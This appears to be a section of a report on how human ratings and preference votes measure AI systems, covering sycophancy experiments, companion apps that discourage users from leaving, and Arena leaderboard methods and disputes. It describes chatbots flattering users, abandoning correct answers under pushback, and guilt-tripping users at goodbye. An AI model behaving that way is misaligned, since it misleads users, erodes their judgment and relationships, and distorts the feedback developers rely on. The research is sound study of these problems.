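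A score can also fail to reflect what the person was trying to do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked in which a player wants to make tomato soup although onion soup takes fewer moves. The player's partner was trained by the method that did best in Strouse and colleagues' experiment. It has learned only from agents that make onion soup, and it spoils the player's plan. If the player then rates it as a bad teammate, the rating fairly reflects how poorly it supported that plan, which the game doesn't score.

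These examples make the second explanation plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. People who agree with "I understand the agent's intentions" may be wrong. Researchers could pause the game, ask players to predict their partner's next move, and see whether those who report more understanding predict better. They could also have people play dozens of games with each partner. If early ratings predicted later scores better than early scores alone did, the ratings would contain information about results that the early scores lack.

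When people are free to stop working with an AI partner, disliking it can reduce what the team achieves. Developers in METR's study held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and people could also hold back work from an AI partner they dislike. A company might then get more from the partner that scores lower per game, if people used it far more often. To find out, the company would have to measure how much work people give each partner and how well that work turns out, since a stated preference only suggests which one they would use.

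## How flattery and emotional pressure change what people report

Unlike a Hanabi bot, a chatbot can flatter its partner, for example by telling a user that their essay is excellent or that their sister started a family argument. Researchers call it sycophancy when a system agrees with, praises or validates a user even though independent judgment would not support doing so. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it was too sycophantic. Milder flattery is harder to detect from users' ratings, because it tends to raise them.

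### Why agreement looks like competence

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were wrong to skip a friend's wedding has no answer key. They do have an opinion, and they can compare the chatbot's answer with it. This is a sensible thing to do. Suppose a user is 80% sure that they were in the right. Half of all advisers are good and reach the correct verdict 90% of the time, and the other half guess. A good adviser then agrees with the user with a probability of

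0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and a guesser agrees with a probability of 0.5. When an adviser agrees, the user should raise the probability that it is a good one from 0.5 to

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5) = 0.60

When it disagrees, the probability drops to 0.34. A good adviser usually disagrees with users who were wrong, so on average they give it a probability of only 0.37. A chatbot that always agrees gets 0.60 from everyone. It even does slightly better than a good adviser among users who were right (0.60 compared with 0.57), because a good adviser sometimes disagrees with them by mistake.

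Agreement makes people feel understood. A listener who disagrees may have understood everything, but the speaker can't easily tell disagreement from misunderstanding. People therefore rate an AI that agrees with them higher, even when its advice is no better.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models flatter people and how people respond. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where readers had voted that the poster had. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases on average.

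The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined they were the poster in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The first also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, while the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

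The table gives the estimated effect of an approving reply, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

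In relative terms, approving replies raised quality ratings by 9% to 15%. They raised people's willingness to return by 13% in both the first and third experiments. People who had imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. After a disapproving reply, 75% of these messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after an approving one.

Participants often described the approving chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which fits the idea that people take agreement as a sign of competence. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants who already saw the dispute from one side would have had little reason to notice that it was missing.

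Participants rated the same replies 0.64 points lower in quality when they thought an AI had written them, but approval changed their view of the dispute about as much as when they thought a person had. A low trust rating is therefore poor evidence that flattery has had no effect.

In the imagined disputes, people gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted the forum's verdict. That verdict reflects the norms of one online community, but it is independent of the participants. Nobody had an independent verdict on the real conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous disputes with fairly low stakes. Some participants were presumably in the right, and the approving chatbot gave them good advice. The third experiment is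 therefore good evidence that approval raises ratings, but weaker evidence that it raises the ratings of bad advice.

None of the three experiments included a neutral reply, so the difference in ratings could mean that approval raised them, disapproval lowered them, or both. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval.

### Feeling understood

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Both ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic version supported the user's view, while the neutral version presented several perspectives without taking a side. The researchers used a second model call to remove leftover praise from the neutral version's replies. The paper's five studies involved 3,075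 people.

In the first study, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on and rated the kinds of support they would want. They wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from either.

Another 391 people then discussed their situation with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic version rated it higher than the others rated the neutral version on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), recognition of their strengths (0.73), and giving them certainty about what to do (0.39). On information, the difference was only 0.07 and not statistically significant. A single overall score would not have shown which ratings differed.

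In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots: the sycophantic one, the neutral one, and a third that challenged their views. When asked to choose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say their choice gave the most objective advice.

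These votes are a valid measure if the chatbot's purpose is comfort, but they are weak evidence about which chatbot would help someone decide whether to end a friendship.

The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some used no AI, and the rest were asked to have 12 conversations with one of the three chatbots. The researchers chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, such as neglecting their sleep or refusing to help someone. After each conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversation more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice than users of the other two.

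They also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Perhaps they got better at explaining themselves, but people can clearly come to feel more understood by a listener that knows them no better than before.

The good feeling after each conversation didn't carry over into general emotional well-being, which was about the same whichever chatbot people used. Users of the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their real social contact than users of the neutral version (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. The difference is small (0.2 standard deviations), and a comparison between two chatbots doesn't by itself show that either group was worse off than people who used none.

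Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends and family. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic version. This narrower gap accounted for 41% of the drop in social satisfaction in a statistical analysis, but the researchers didn't vary the gap directly, so other causes are possible.

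The explanation fits adaptation-level theory, in which people judge new experiences against past ones. If the explanation is right, people used to a flattering assistant might also rate a candid one lower than they otherwise would. None of these studies tested that.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and they were no less able to take the other person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues had asked different questions, so this isn't a failed replication of their experiments. But it suggests that some of the large effects they found on people's view of their quarrels came from the disapproving replies, which made people doubt themselves, and not only from the flattering ones.

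### Accuracy or tone

A chatbot that flatters users may also abandon a correct answer when they object to it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people prefer assistants that do this. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. They told the "objective" persona to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They told another to be mildly flattering and a third to be strongly flattering, and gave the default persona no special instructions.

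Before involving any users, Naveed and Fain ran the personas through standard tests. In one, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for wrong or alternative ones. In another, the model judged each of 1,591 disputes twice, once from each side's account.

| Persona | General knowledge, no pressure | Accuracy after pressure | Told both sides they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
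| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly flattering | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

All four personas had about the same knowledge, but they differed in how easily a user could talk them out of correct answers. For a user who never argues with the assistant, the default persona may be about as accurate as the objective one.

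Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the personas. On five-point scales, they gave the objective persona an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. The gap in how respectful the personas seemed was larger still, at 0.78 points after statistical adjustment.

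The flattering personas scored no higher than the default on any of these ratings. One likely reason is that the default was already flattering. In a survey-based test with two possible answers, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, versus 54.8% for the objective persona. An average of 4.41 out of 5 also leaves little room for improvement. With about 50 people per persona, the study could also have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

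Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but satisfaction in conversations about policy, where there was no correct answer to defend, so their study doesn't show that people prefer an inaccurate assistant. Participants never saw the default give in on a fact, but they did talk to an assistant that pointed out problems in their reasoning. Their confidence in their own opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the default, although this result is less certain. Some participants may have disliked being less sure, even if they had good reason to be.

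Tone is another possible cause. Naveed and Fain instructed the objective persona to stay respectful, but its ratings fell furthest on respect. They acknowledge that their instructions changed both agreement and tone, so they can't separate their effects.

The other experiments suggest that tone is only part of the explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their chatbots the same instructions on tone, and most people still chose the one that agreed with them. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a warm style made no significant difference to quality ratings, while approval did. But neither study varied how tactfully the chatbot disagreed, which is different from how warm its style was in general. A better test would have an assistant agree or disagree, bluntly or tactfully, on questions with known answers. If tactful disagreement scored as well as agreement, developers could fix the problem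 by training their models to disagree tactfully.

In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, including a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, then revised them after getting feedback from one of the personas. People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default and 7 for the mildly flattering persona. An AI grader that didn't know which persona had helped rated the final emails about equally good. Adjusted scores for the other personas were within 0.05 points of the default on a scale from 0 to 5, and differences much larger than 0.2 points are unlikely.

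Candour therefore had no measurable benefit here. The task may have been too easy for candour to matter, since most people can write an email complaining about headphones without much help. On a harder task, such as writing a business plan, an assistant that hid a serious flaw would presumably do more damage.

### Ratings that come before the consequences

These experiments used short conversations that researchers had arranged. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied feedback from ordinary users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that the assistant could lead someone to believe or do things that their own judgment would not support. They distinguish three patterns:

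- The assistant could distort the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming that colleagues are spying on them.
- It could replace the user's value judgments, for instance by declaring their partner toxic and telling them to leave.
- It could take over the user's actions, for instance by writing a message to an ex that the user sends unchanged.

Severe cases are rare. In about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic found severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300, for replaced judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for delegated actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, with each pattern appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Sycophantic validation was the most common way the assistant could distort beliefs. Users usually asked for such responses, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom objected to the answer.

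Sharma and colleagues then analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three patterns, conversations with moderate or severe potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. This held within each subject area, so the difference can't be explained just by people rating personal conversations more generously than coding help.

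The ratings were different when the conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened. The share of thumbs up was well below average when users seemed to have acted on the assistant's words or adopted its judgments against their own values, but still above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

It is plausible that people rate a conversation by what they know at the time. Someone who asks for a message to an ex-partner gets a polished one and presses thumbs up. If the message makes the ex furious, the user may come back, say so and press thumbs down. Someone who leaves a conversation wrongly believing that their colleagues are spying on them has no such reason to change their rating, because they don't know the belief is false. A later survey could record the first user's change of mind, but the second user would give the same answer a month later.

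However, part of this result follows from how the researchers identified these cases. To tell that someone had acted against their own values, they looked for signs such as regret ("I should have listened to my intuition"), and a person who writes that is unlikely to press thumbs up. Signs of a newly adopted false belief included compliments such as "you've opened my eyes". The two groups' ratings would therefore differ even if the harms were equally visible to users. The researchers also couldn't identify regret that users never mentioned to Claude.

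The higher ratings for potentially harmful conversations are less open to this objection, because the researchers judged the potential for harm separately from the user's satisfaction. But they couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Anthropic also notes that the users who leave ratings are unusual, because they tend to react to conversations that went especially well or badly. A language model classified the conversations, although its severity ratings were within one level of human ratings in over 95% of cases. The study is stronger evidence that thumbs ratings don't reliably warn developers about these conversations than that users prefer them.

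### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Flattery makes people rate a system more highly. Other kinds of emotional influence keep people talking without making them like the system. In companion apps, for example, a chatbot plays a friend or romantic partner. When a user says goodbye, the chatbot might say they are leaving too soon, hint at a secret it was about to share, or claim it will suffer without them. Some chatbots pressure the user to answer one more question, and some write as if they were physically holding the user back.

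According to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, over a third of farewell responses from leading apps used tactics like these. Five of the six companies studied used them, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). In experiments, the tactics kept people chatting after they had said goodbye, even members of the general public who had talked to the chatbot for only about five minutes.

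People stayed out of curiosity or anger at the chatbot's attempt to stop them leaving, and enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. Participants described feeling angry, guilty or creeped out. If a user says goodnight, the chatbot objects, and the user sends four increasingly irritated messages before closing the app, the log will show four extra messages and several extra minutes. A company that evaluates its app by conversation length would count this as an improvement.

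Here, asking users would have revealed the problem. In a final experiment, the manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or speak badly of it to others. People who say they will quit don't always do it, but their answers show that time spent in an app can rise while the experience gets worse. This is a reason to collect experience ratings even when engagement data are free.

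Satisfaction ratings can expose emotional pressure, but they are much less useful for detecting flattery, because flattered users are pleased. A company could also build a chatbot that praises users throughout a conversation and makes them feel guilty when they leave. If the praise outweighed the guilt, the overall rating would look fine. Asking users separately whether they felt free to leave would be more informative.

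### When people notice

Flattery and pressure are both less effective if people recognise them. In the companion-app experiments, people who saw the farewell as manipulative were less likely to stay out of curiosity. For flattery, the earlier calculation shows why suspicion matters. It assumed that bad advisers guess. Suppose instead that the bad half always agree, and that the user knows this. When an adviser agrees, the probability that it is a good one is now

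0.74 / (0.74 + 1) = 0.43

so agreement lowers the user's trust from 0.5 instead of raising it. Disagreement would prove that the adviser is good, since the bad ones never disagree.

Some evidence suggests that flattery can be less welcome than its average effect implies. Naveed and Fain cite earlier research in which more agreement did not always increase trust; the effect depended on the task and on how the system expressed agreement. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, approval raised people's belief in the adviser's integrity by an estimated 0.61 points, but this gain was 0.57 points smaller when the reply was also warm and human-like. Perhaps warmth and approval together seemed insincere. The estimated reduction is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about zero to 1.14, and a reduction of 0.57 points would shrink the gain in trust without reversing it.

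Preferences also varied between people. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, 45.4% of participants did not choose the sycophantic chatbot. All participants had just talked to it and two others about the same situation, a comparison that most users of a single assistant lack. The majority still chose the sycophantic one, so offering people alternatives doesn't seem to be enough to protect them.

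Users can also enjoy flattery they recognise, as when someone knows that a chatbot praises every poem but still likes hearing that theirs is good. Evaluators measuring flattery therefore can't rely on either users' suspicions or their satisfaction. It is more informative to give the system both sides of the same dispute, as Naveed and Fain did, and count how often it sides with whoever is asking. Sometimes neither party is at fault, so the right figure isn't zero, but a persona that clears both parties in 62.7% of disputes is telling many people what they want to hear. Each of them would see only their own conversation and could be satisfied with it.

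## Public leaderboards built on preference votes

Public leaderboards turn large numbers of users' preferences into a ranking of AI systems. The best known is Arena, which two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, founded in 2023. It was previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. By June 2026, it had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. Developers cite Arena ranks when they advertise new models, so it matters what the votes measure and how easily a company can influence them.

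### From a vote to a rank

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts and vote on the answers from two unnamed models, so they are participants rather than outside raters, although they may take part for less than a minute.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each system a strength score. The difference between two scores determines how often one system should beat the other:

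P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

If model A has a score of 1450 and model B a score of 1350, model A should win about 64% of decisive votes, because 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) is about 0.64. With a gap of 10 points it should win 51.4%, an advantage no individual user would notice.

A computer finds the set of scores that makes the actual votes most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so Arena fixed the scale by giving one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also describes how Arena handles ties. A decisive vote counts as two wins for the preferred model, and a tie counts as one win for each model. The 64% therefore includes half of the ties. If 20 out of 100 votes are ties, model A wins 54 and loses 26, which is about 68% of the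 decisive votes. Arena's published calculation treated "both are bad" as an ordinary tie, so the scores barely reflect voters' rising standards.

The rating model also predicts results for pairs that have never been compared. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C 76% of the time. This lets Arena rank hundreds of models without collecting many votes on every pair. But the rating model treats strength as a single quantity. If A writes better code and C writes better poems, the winner depends on what visitors ask for, and a change in the mix of prompts can change the ranking even though neither A nor C has changed.

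Arena doesn't choose its voters, whereas Petrova and colleagues recruited participants for their leaderboard, HUMAINE. Voting on Arena is also optional, and by June 2026 its users had held more than 700 million conversations, over eight for every vote. Some of those conversations involved only one model, so users had nothing to compare, but the people who vote may still differ from those who don't.

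### What a vote measures

A vote shows which answer a visitor preferred, but not why. They may have chosen the correct answer, the one that was easier to read, or the one that agreed with them. When both answers are correct, the vote depends on other qualities. Strong models produce many such pairs, so votes can become less informative about correctness as models improve.

The evidence that visitors agree with experts comes from an early test in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), in which graduate students at Berkeley judged 160 comparisons, using search engines to check facts. The students agreed with the visitors' votes in 72% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%, so visitors' votes predicted an expert's choice almost as well as another expert's judgment did. But all the comparisons were between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two clearly weaker models, so the result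 is weak evidence about votes between two leading models today.

Voters can also mistake signs of accuracy for accuracy. Citations, for example, let readers check an answer, but few readers do. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on models that search the web and cite their sources. They found that people preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims.

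The number of claims alone makes it impractical for voters to check answers. For a factuality ranking it launched in July 2026, Arena labelled more than 1.3 million claims from roughly 130,000 text comparisons and over 700,000 from 40,000 search comparisons. To vote for the more accurate answer, someone would have to look up an average of about 10 claims per text comparison and 17 per search comparison.

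The factuality ranking combines these labels with the votes in one Bradley-Terry model, giving the labels a default weight of 25%. According to Arena, neither an inaccurate model nor an accurate but unhelpful one can rank first. The 25% is a value judgment, like any other weight between satisfaction and success. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* defines a factual claim as one that credible online sources show to be true. At launch, users had to switch the adjustment on, so most people still saw a preference ranking without it.

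### Length, formatting and tone

Arena has tried to remove the effect of presentation with an adjustment called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) introduced it in *Does Style Matter?*. They added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in lists) + …

The features also include headings and bold text. The calculation estimates the models' strengths and the β weights together. If a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long, the calculation attributes the extra wins to length and counts them less toward the model's strength.

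Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249 for a difference of one standard deviation, compared with 0.031 for lists. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time, the same advantage as 43 points on Arena's scale. Style control lowered GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini in the ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. A longer answer may have won because it covered something the shorter one left out, and style control then removes credit the model deserved. To tell whether people prefer length itself or the added content, researchers would have to lengthen answers without adding anything useful and see whether people still preferred them. Style control also adjusts only for features Arena counts, so flattery and charm still affect the score.

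When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that its Maverick model had scored 1417 on Arena's leaderboard, which put it in second place. Meta had earned that score with an experimental version optimised for conversation, which wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis and was not the version people could download. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves, and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. When Arena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd.

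Style control had lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth. Perhaps that version was better in substance too, or perhaps voters liked things about its tone that the adjustment didn't cover. The rankings don't show which. Either way, customers who chose Llama 4 for its score would have got a different model from the one people had voted for.

### Private testing

Meta had also tried many versions before choosing one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private Meta models on the site in the month before Llama 4's release. They analysed data on about 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and found that Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also benefited from extensive private testing. Developers didn't have to publish scores for versions they chose not to release.

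The best of many scores can be high by luck. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and each gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Random variation gives the scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the highest will on average be about two standard deviations, or 13 points, too high. With only 300 votes per copy, it would be about 40 points too high.

Singh and colleagues argued from simulations and an experiment on the live site that this lets companies game the ranking. Arena replied that the simulation, which produced gains of over 100 points, used an arbitrary amount of variation. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the result of the simple calculation, and said the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also disputed an example from the experiment, in which two copies of the same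 model scored 1069 and 1054, because the margins of error were around 20 points or more.

Arena is probably right that luck alone adds little to a model's score once the model has thousands of fresh votes. An 11-point gain raises the chance of winning a vote only from 50% to 51.6%, although that could still change the order of closely matched models. But the 27 versions presumably differed. If voters liked some more than others, the company could pick the most appealing one, and its score would hold up as new votes came in.

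Arena considers this an advantage because it "helps providers identify their best models". Whether it does depends on why people voted for the winning version, since a flattering tone can win votes as easily as clear explanations can.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit each company to a few tests at once, for example three. Arena didn't agree to publish all scores, because its policy was to report only on publicly available models. It did promise that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The new votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but readers still wouldn't know how many versions the company had rejected or how they had scored.

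The two sides also disagreed about whether all companies had the same opportunity to test unreleased models. Singh and colleagues said that the testing policy was unstated and that only some companies had access. Arena pointed out that it had published its rules in March 2024 and had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they said the company had launched private versions only to carry out the study. The nine tests show that Cohere could get access when it asked, but they don't show that every developer knew this was possible.

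Private testing has continued. OpenAI tried GPT-5 on LMArena under a codename before its release, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

### Unequal data

Each time a model appears in a comparison, its developer can learn what people ask and which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated how much of this data different developers had received.

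| Developers | Share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| All with proprietary models | 61.4% |
| OpenAI alone | 20.4% |
| Google alone | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models combined | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models combined | 8.9% |

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, while a fully open-source model comes with more of what is needed to rebuild it. Arena objected to the low figure for open models and gave its own, 40.9%, which counts both kinds. The two open groups in the table add up to 38.6%, which nearly matches Arena's figure, so the dispute is mostly about what counts as open.

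Some of the imbalance was deliberate, because Arena shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors better answers. On some days, a model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. This is a reasonable way to run a popular website, but it gives leading developers more information they can use to stay ahead.

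Singh and colleagues trained models on varying shares of Arena data to estimate how much it helps. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. Arena replied that an AI judge, not human voters, scores that test. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to Arena's kind of prompt, but it doesn't show how far the model would rise in the public ranking.

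Removing models from the site can also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had effectively stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the score it earned from past visitors and opponents. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that these old votes still predict how the retired model would do against current ones, but they don't if people now ask harder questions and newer models handle them better. Arena promised to mark retired models more clearly.

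### How fragile the top rank is

Even without strategic behaviour, the difference between first and second place may depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the order. In one Chatbot Arena data set, removing 0.003% of the votes, or about two in a set of 50,000 to 60,000, was enough to replace the top model.

Researchers estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and fitted the scores again, because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long. Surprising results affect a score most. If a leading model is expected to beat a weak one 95% of the time, a loss differs from the prediction by 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent. A single visitor who preferred the weak model's answer, for whatever reason, can therefore affect the scores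 more than a typical voter.

This is a worst case, and two votes chosen at random would almost never change the leader. A model 100 points ahead would stay ahead, so the result doesn't make the whole ranking unreliable. But when two models are almost level, the top rank doesn't establish which is better. A range of ranks would show this uncertainty better than a single position.

Expert votes on MT-bench, a set of carefully written questions, produced a more robust ranking. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the experts and the questions, but wider gaps between the models could also explain it, since robustness in their study depended on the size of the gap. Rankings based on human votes were no more fragile overall than those based on AI judges, so replacing the voters with a language model wouldn't fix the fragility.

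People can also try to change a ranking on purpose. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred dishonest votes could change the top positions. Hiding the models' names gives some protection, but only while voters can't tell which model wrote an answer. The operators of a leaderboard that affects investment and sales therefore need to check for coordinated voting as well as random error.

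### Trained voters instead of visitors

Some of these weaknesses come from asking casual visitors for one quick, unexplained choice. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the anonymous pairs but changed almost everything else about the vote. They tested how well 15 models could play a character in a social situation. In one scene, two former colleagues meet in a café. One has raised money for his company, and the other has learned that his department is being reorganised. The model has to write what the first man thinks and says next.

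At least three trained annotators judged each pair. They chose the better response or marked both as good or both as poor, and the majority decided. If all three disagreed, the researchers discarded the sample. Annotators also explained their judgments in writing and rated nine aspects separately, including how well the model had understood the characters' emotions and how appropriate its final behaviour was. Long, unstructured reasoning had made this difficult in a pilot study, so the researchers had the models set out their reasoning under fixed headings.

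The resulting votes showed almost no bias towards longer responses, but the study doesn't isolate which change was responsible. Voters who must explain a choice may be less likely to reward length for its own sake. The fixed format also made it easier to find the relevant part of a long response, and a line of conversation in a café has less room for padding than an essay.

This kind of care is expensive. The researchers spent $132,400 to recruit and train annotators and collected 17,676 votes, about $7.50 per vote. The annotators were also outside raters reading a scene someone else had set up. They could judge whether a reply would comfort Jamie, the friend with the troubled department, but nobody was in Jamie's position. A platform like Arena could get more careful judgments from participants by asking some visitors to explain their votes, but it might lose those who don't want to write.

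### Votes and real engagement

The model that wins votes on Arena may not be the one people keep using, because votes come after a short exchange, while continued use depends on price, habit and how the model performs over months. The most relevant recent data comes from *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares human and AI answers on question-and-answer sites. The study collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by the votes they had received. Sorting within each question removes the advantage of answering a popular question, but not the advantage of posting early.

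Models from four families then wrote answers aimed at each level of engagement. For higher levels, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among the real answers, however, the popular ones stood out more for emotion and memorable expression, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with lower popularity.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple predictor on the AI answers and tested it on the real ones. Its predictions correlated with the real levels at between −0.10 and −0.04, and its top choice was right in 24% to 26% of cases, about as often as a random guess among four. The models' answers followed a consistent pattern, but it did not match what engaged people on these sites.

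Zhang and colleagues use "AI preference" to mean this idea, so their results don't show whether people's own preference votes predict engagement. In one part of the study, people compared matched real answers with AI answers that the researchers had edited to remove excessive explanation. They preferred the edited answers in 67.4% of pairs, even though they more often judged the real answers to be human. But nobody had posted the edited answers on the sites, so it is unknown how many votes they would have received there.

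Votes on Reddit are also only one form of engagement. A reader can upvote an answer and never return to the site, or spend an hour arguing with an answer they dislike. To find out whether Arena votes predict lasting use, researchers would have to record which of two assistants each person prefers, assign them one of the two at random, and see how many people are still using their assigned assistant a few months later. Until someone does this, a company has little basis for using a high rank to predict how many users it will keep.

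The study is a reason to check language models' predictions of what people will like against real people's preferences. The quality of such predictions also matters for leaderboards, because Arena introduced AutoEval in July 2026 to give new models a calibrated rating while human votes accumulate. In September, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

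### Arena as a business

Arena now earns money from the developers it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that provides detailed analyses drawn from its users, to AI developers and other companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue reached $100 million within eight months. This figure is based on customers' usage rather than subscriptions, so it could fall quickly. In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the investment firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round.

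A company in this position has reason both to keep its biggest customers happy and to protect its reputation for fairness. None of the evidence shows that Arena changes scores for customers. But the choices that Singh and colleagues criticised, such as how many versions a developer may test and how often each model appears, affect the ranking without anyone altering a vote. Public rules for these choices are therefore more important than they were when Arena was a university project.

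### What votes miss when models act

Arena has itself moved beyond votes for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or web search. A visitor can compare two short answers easily, but not two hour-long attempts to repair a program. For its Agent Arena leaderboard, launched in 2026, Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. In one week, users gave these agents 160,480 tasks, most often writing code. The leaderboard began with five signals:

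| Signal | What counts as good | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on a task is "approve" | User |
| Praise or complaint | More messages of praise than of complaint | User |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's response to a correction | User |
| Command-line recovery | Few further commands before the agent recovers from its own error | Log |
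| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | Log |

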